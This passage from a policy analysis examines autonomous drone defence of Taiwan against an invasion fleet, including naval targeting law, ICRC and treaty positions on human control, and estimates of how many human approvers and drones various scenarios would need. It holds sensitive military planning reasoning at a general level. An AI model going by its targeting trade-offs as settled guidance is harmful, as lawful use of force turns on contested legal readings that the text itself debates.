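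The other precedent is automatic missile defence on warships. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic, and the Aegis combat system has a comparable mode for launching its own missiles. Navies accept this because people react too slowly. A missile that comes over the horizon 25 km away at 290 metres per second arrives in 86 seconds, and a gun with a range of 1.5 km has about five seconds to hit it. A landing craft leaves more time for a decision, because it takes nearly eleven minutes to cover the last 5 km.

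Targets are also easier to identify in automatic defence. Few civilian craft fly at a warship just above the waves at that speed, whereas a ferry full of soldiers looks like any other ferry. The gun is also on the ship, where the crew can switch it off.

Even so, in February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett*, in automatic mode, fired at decoy chaff from the battleship USS *Missouri* and hit the battleship with four rounds. A Chinese decoy barge could fool a drone in much the same way and put nearby civilian boats, which have no armour, at risk.

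### Which ships the defenders may attack

No modern treaty covers the whole law of targeting at sea. The usual starting point is the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), in which experts restated the law as they understood it. The US Naval War College issued the Newport Manual in 2023 and revised it in April 2025. *On the Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (Satō, 2025, in Japanese) describes it as a working handbook for commanders, staff and legal advisers, written by experts from six countries acting in a personal capacity. Neither manual is legally binding, but both draw on binding treaties and customary rules.

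The law of naval warfare would bind Taiwan just as it binds China, even though Taiwan would be the victim of the attack. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, which compares the two manuals, notes that the Newport Manual fully preserves this principle of equal application. China might call the war an internal matter, which would complicate the rules on neutral shipping, but the duty to spare civilians applies in civil wars too.

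Under the San Remo rules, forces may attack only military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage at the time. A warship qualifies by its nature. A Chinese merchant ship is exempt from attack but can lose that exemption by, for example, carrying troops or resupplying warships (Doswald-Beck, ed., 1995, *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*). A ferry with a battalion on board is therefore a lawful target, although its crew are civilians. An empty ferry returning for more troops is probably still a lawful target because it is working for the landing force. A ferry carrying only civilian passengers is exempt.

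This makes the legal problem somewhat smaller than the practical problem of wasted drones. Many of the 1,000 other vessels in the middle case would be militia boats and decoys. A militia boat that scouts for the fleet or draws fire for it is very likely a lawful target, even if hitting it is a poor use of eight drones. The law protects fishermen and merchant crews who have no part in the invasion, and nobody can say beforehand what share of the 1,000 vessels would be theirs.

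Some vessels remain legally protected during a battle. *The humanity compass* (2025), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 covers hospital ships and the wounded and shipwrecked of the armed forces, and that a 1977 protocol extended this to civilians at sea. A drone with a radar that locks on to any ship cannot recognise a hospital ship or a disabled transport that has surrendered. An order to attack any vessel is therefore lawful only if something else keeps the drones away from such ships, for example a box that excludes the hospital ship's known position.

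### Precautions and warnings

Under the San Remo rules, those who plan or decide on an attack must also take all feasible measures to find out whether protected vessels are present, and choose weapons and methods that limit harm to them. These duties don't require a separate decision for each weapon. A commander can meet the duty to look for protected vessels while drawing a kill box, by checking radar tracks, ships' identification signals and pictures from scouting drones.

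It is harder to say what the duty requires after launch. Commanders must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive, but drones that cannot send pictures back will not show them this. On one reading, a commander who did everything feasible before launch has met the duty. On a stricter reading, a commander who chose drones without a link when drones with a working one were available failed to choose the method that would have limited the harm. Commanders would then have a legal reason to keep a link wherever one could survive, and the tests of cheap photograph links recommended earlier would serve a legal purpose as well as a military one.

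Neutral merchant ships have stronger protection than Chinese ones. They lose it if, for example, they sail in convoy with Chinese warships or act as auxiliaries for Chinese forces. Before attacking on some other grounds, such as carrying military supplies, Taiwan must warn the ship if circumstances permit, so that it can change course or unload. Taiwan could declare a danger zone, but under the San Remo Manual the same law applies inside the zone as outside, and Taiwan would have to announce the zone's limits and duration publicly.

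The Nuremberg tribunal similarly found in 1946 that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the law by ordering neutral ships sunk without warning in declared zones. It didn't base his sentence on this breach, partly because the British and Americans had also sunk ships on sight.

Neutral ships would not need much warning. The Strait is roughly 370 km from end to end, so a merchant ship in the middle could get out in under seven hours at 15 knots. If Taiwan broadcast the warning when the first missiles fell, even a fleet that sailed at that moment would take more than three hours to reach the outer layer, and a neutral ship could cover 90 km by then. Fishing boats are slower and might not hear the broadcast, so defenders would still have to check for them before opening a box.

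The ICRC wants tighter rules than these. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can predict. It would allow others only with limits on their targets, duration, area and scale, and only if a person can step in and switch them off. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, again urged governments to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

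The ICRC suggests limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. A kill-box drone could then attack a destroyer or a landing ship, but a person would have to approve an attack on a ferry or fishing boat that is a target only because it carries soldiers. In the middle case, civilian ferries and landing craft are 100 of the 400 transports. In the high case, fishing boats alone are three-quarters of the transports, and the limit would leave the outer layer with little to attack.

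The rule makes sense because software can learn to recognise a destroyer by its shape but can't tell from a ferry's shape who is aboard. The ICRC's *Waging warfare at sea* (2026), another blog post, counts ferries as merchant vessels and argues that the traditional law was not written for shipping on today's scale. China's use of civilian ships for the landing makes that problem worse for the defenders.

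### The case for letting weapons choose

Pettyjohn and Campbell accept that their plan gives up efficient targeting for "unrestricted strikes on any ship approaching Taiwan". Their best argument is that a defence that needs only the fleet's rough position can keep fighting after it loses its communications links and headquarters. Also, after days of bombardment, most ships heading for a landing beach alongside Chinese destroyers would be hostile.

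That argument supports a kill box better than hitting "any ship". Checking for neutral traffic, excluding hospital ships and setting an expiry time all happen before launch, so they don't depend on the links the PLA would cut. The plan leaves room for such limits. Pettyjohn and Campbell want the defence ministry to review its drone concepts and publish an unclassified version, which could state how large a box may be, who may open one and for how long.

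The Belfer Center report makes a broader case for fully autonomous weapons, arguing that if American forces have none, China can defeat their drones by jamming alone. It recommends involving lawyers and targeting specialists in training the software, and it prioritizes accuracy and a traceable record over software that can explain its choices. It also predicts that American leaders would keep these weapons out of a blockade, apart from roles such as gathering intelligence and laying smart mines. That limit is sensible because most ships near a blockaded Taiwan would be civilian, and a ship's presence there would be little evidence of its purpose.

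### The case for a person in every attack

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, set out one of the strictest positions in 2014. He ranked five levels of human control, from a person who deliberates about a target before any attack to a weapon that picks its target alone. He rejected the veto because a short time limit leaves the person no time to doubt. He also rejected having software pick the target and a person merely approve it, because people defer to the machine. The experiments on automation bias offer considerable support for his view.

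His position has another advantage in a battle with thousands of identical drones, because drones with the same software would all repeat the same mistake, while officers' mistakes vary. If the software misidentified one class of passenger ferry as a landing ship, every drone that encountered such a ferry would attack it, and a commander without a link to the drones might not learn of the error until the raids were over.

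A rule that a person must choose every ship would weaken the defence most in the outer layer. If 59 per cent of requests got no answer, the rule would keep more than half the working drones there from attacking. It would make little difference nearer the shore, where pilots already choose their targets.

Others want human control over each attack without saying that each weapon needs a decision. Article 36, a British group that helped to popularise the phrase "meaningful human control", called for such control over "individual attacks". In law an attack can include several uses of force against several objects, so a salvo at a group of landing craft might count as one attack. Deciding how many ships one approval may cover therefore means deciding how large an attack can become before human control over it stops being meaningful.

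### The treaty talks

Halfway through a UN-backed conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Just before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The strongest reason for acting early is that governments find it much easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces depend on it.

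The conference was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to make it binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026.

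Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text changed on the last night of negotiations. The proposed protocol was reduced to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still included a commitment to negotiate prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia objected, and those words were gone by half past three. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and blames the United States as well as Russia for weakening earlier drafts. Either country, or any other party, can still veto binding rules.

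China supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but its narrow definition of them limits what the ban would cover. Breaking Defense has reported that Beijing counts a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it down. A Hellscape drone that had lost its communications link might meet both conditions. But China's 2018 position paper also required the weapon to learn and expand its abilities by itself, which a drone does not need to do to attack any ship in a set area.

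Taiwan is not a UN member and could not join the convention, so a treaty would bind it only if the rules became customary law or Taiwan adopted them voluntarily. If Taiwan adopted them and China stayed outside, the rules would limit only the defender. Supporters can answer that the laws of war do not depend on whether the enemy obeys them, and that fishermen in the Strait need protection from both sides.

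### Washington, Beijing and Taipei

The United States and China have begun to discuss the subject with each other. In November 2024 the White House said that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). Both countries later declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain (Geopolitechs, *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*). CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argues for modest steps to prevent accidents, without unrealistic limits on new weapons.

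The United States and China then agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' texts, in which they also promise a channel for AI incidents. Neither government mentions approval of strikes in the quoted passages.

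Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen in November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

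The agreement as Bessent described it might change nothing in the Strait. He first referred to "any military decisions" but then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Defending Taiwan against an invasion would be a single major operation, ordered by a person. Under the second wording, every form of approval in the table at the start of this section therefore complies, including the standing order to attack any vessel.

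Taiwan does not appear to have published a rule on how much human approval its drones need. In March 2025 the defence ministry told parliament that, after a sudden Chinese attack, units would carry out their missions under decentralised command without waiting for orders. This policy delegates authority to people in advance, but does not settle whether a unit may let a weapon choose its target. Pettyjohn and Campbell find that Taiwan lacks clear doctrine for this kind of defence in general.

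### Whether the numbers force the choice

The claim that the number of strikes needed would force commanders to approve attacks in advance holds only if each weapon needs its own approval, a small central staff gives the approvals, and approval must come after launch. If each ship needed only one approval, a small staff would not be overwhelmed. A large staff could handle one approval per weapon. If approval could come before launch, officers could do much of the work before the fleet came within range.

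| Where | Does each weapon need its own approval? | Must approvers be few and central? | Must approval come after launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer layer, in the air and on the surface | Only if a person is to choose the ship each weapon hits | No, but remote approvers need a link | Yes, if a person is to choose the ship |
| Outer layer, under water | No | No | It cannot, because the link is too poor |
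| Middle layer | No, one per landing craft is enough | No, though one approver can handle a wave | Usually not |
| Last 5 km | No, one per landing craft is enough | No, pilots can approve | No |
| Beach | No | No | No |

Neither the law of naval warfare nor Directive 3000.09 supports the premise about separate approvals. The premise is closest to true over the outer layer once each drone has found a different ship, but even there 17 approvers would be enough, as calculated earlier.

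An army chooses whether to limit approval to a few people at headquarters. There is a fair reason to do so, since headquarters may know of a hospital ship or friendly boat that a truck commander doesn't. But it can send the commander a list of protected ships and areas before the battle. Taiwan's policy of decentralised command already relies on junior officers to act without asking.

Whether approval has to come after launch depends on how far away the target is. In the last 5 km, and usually in the middle layer too, the defenders can see a landing craft before they launch at it. In the outer layer, the launch crews may never have had a picture of the ship.

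Goldstein's armada of small boats is the hardest case near the shore. If 2,000 boats carrying ten soldiers each made the final run in the same ten minutes, the defenders would need to approve attacks at a rate of 12,000 an hour, which would take 143 approvers at 30 seconds per approval. At eight drones per boat, they would also need 16,000 drones and, with two flights per pilot, 8,000 pilots. The defence would run out of pilots long before it ran out of approvers, and if pilots had the authority to approve attacks, it would not need the 143 approvers.

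In the outer layer, whether people can approve each attack depends little on the size of the fleet or the number of requests. Even if the fleet were a tenth of the size, a drone out of contact would still have to choose its own ship. With perfect links, 167 approvers could answer ten times as many requests, or 14,000 an hour.
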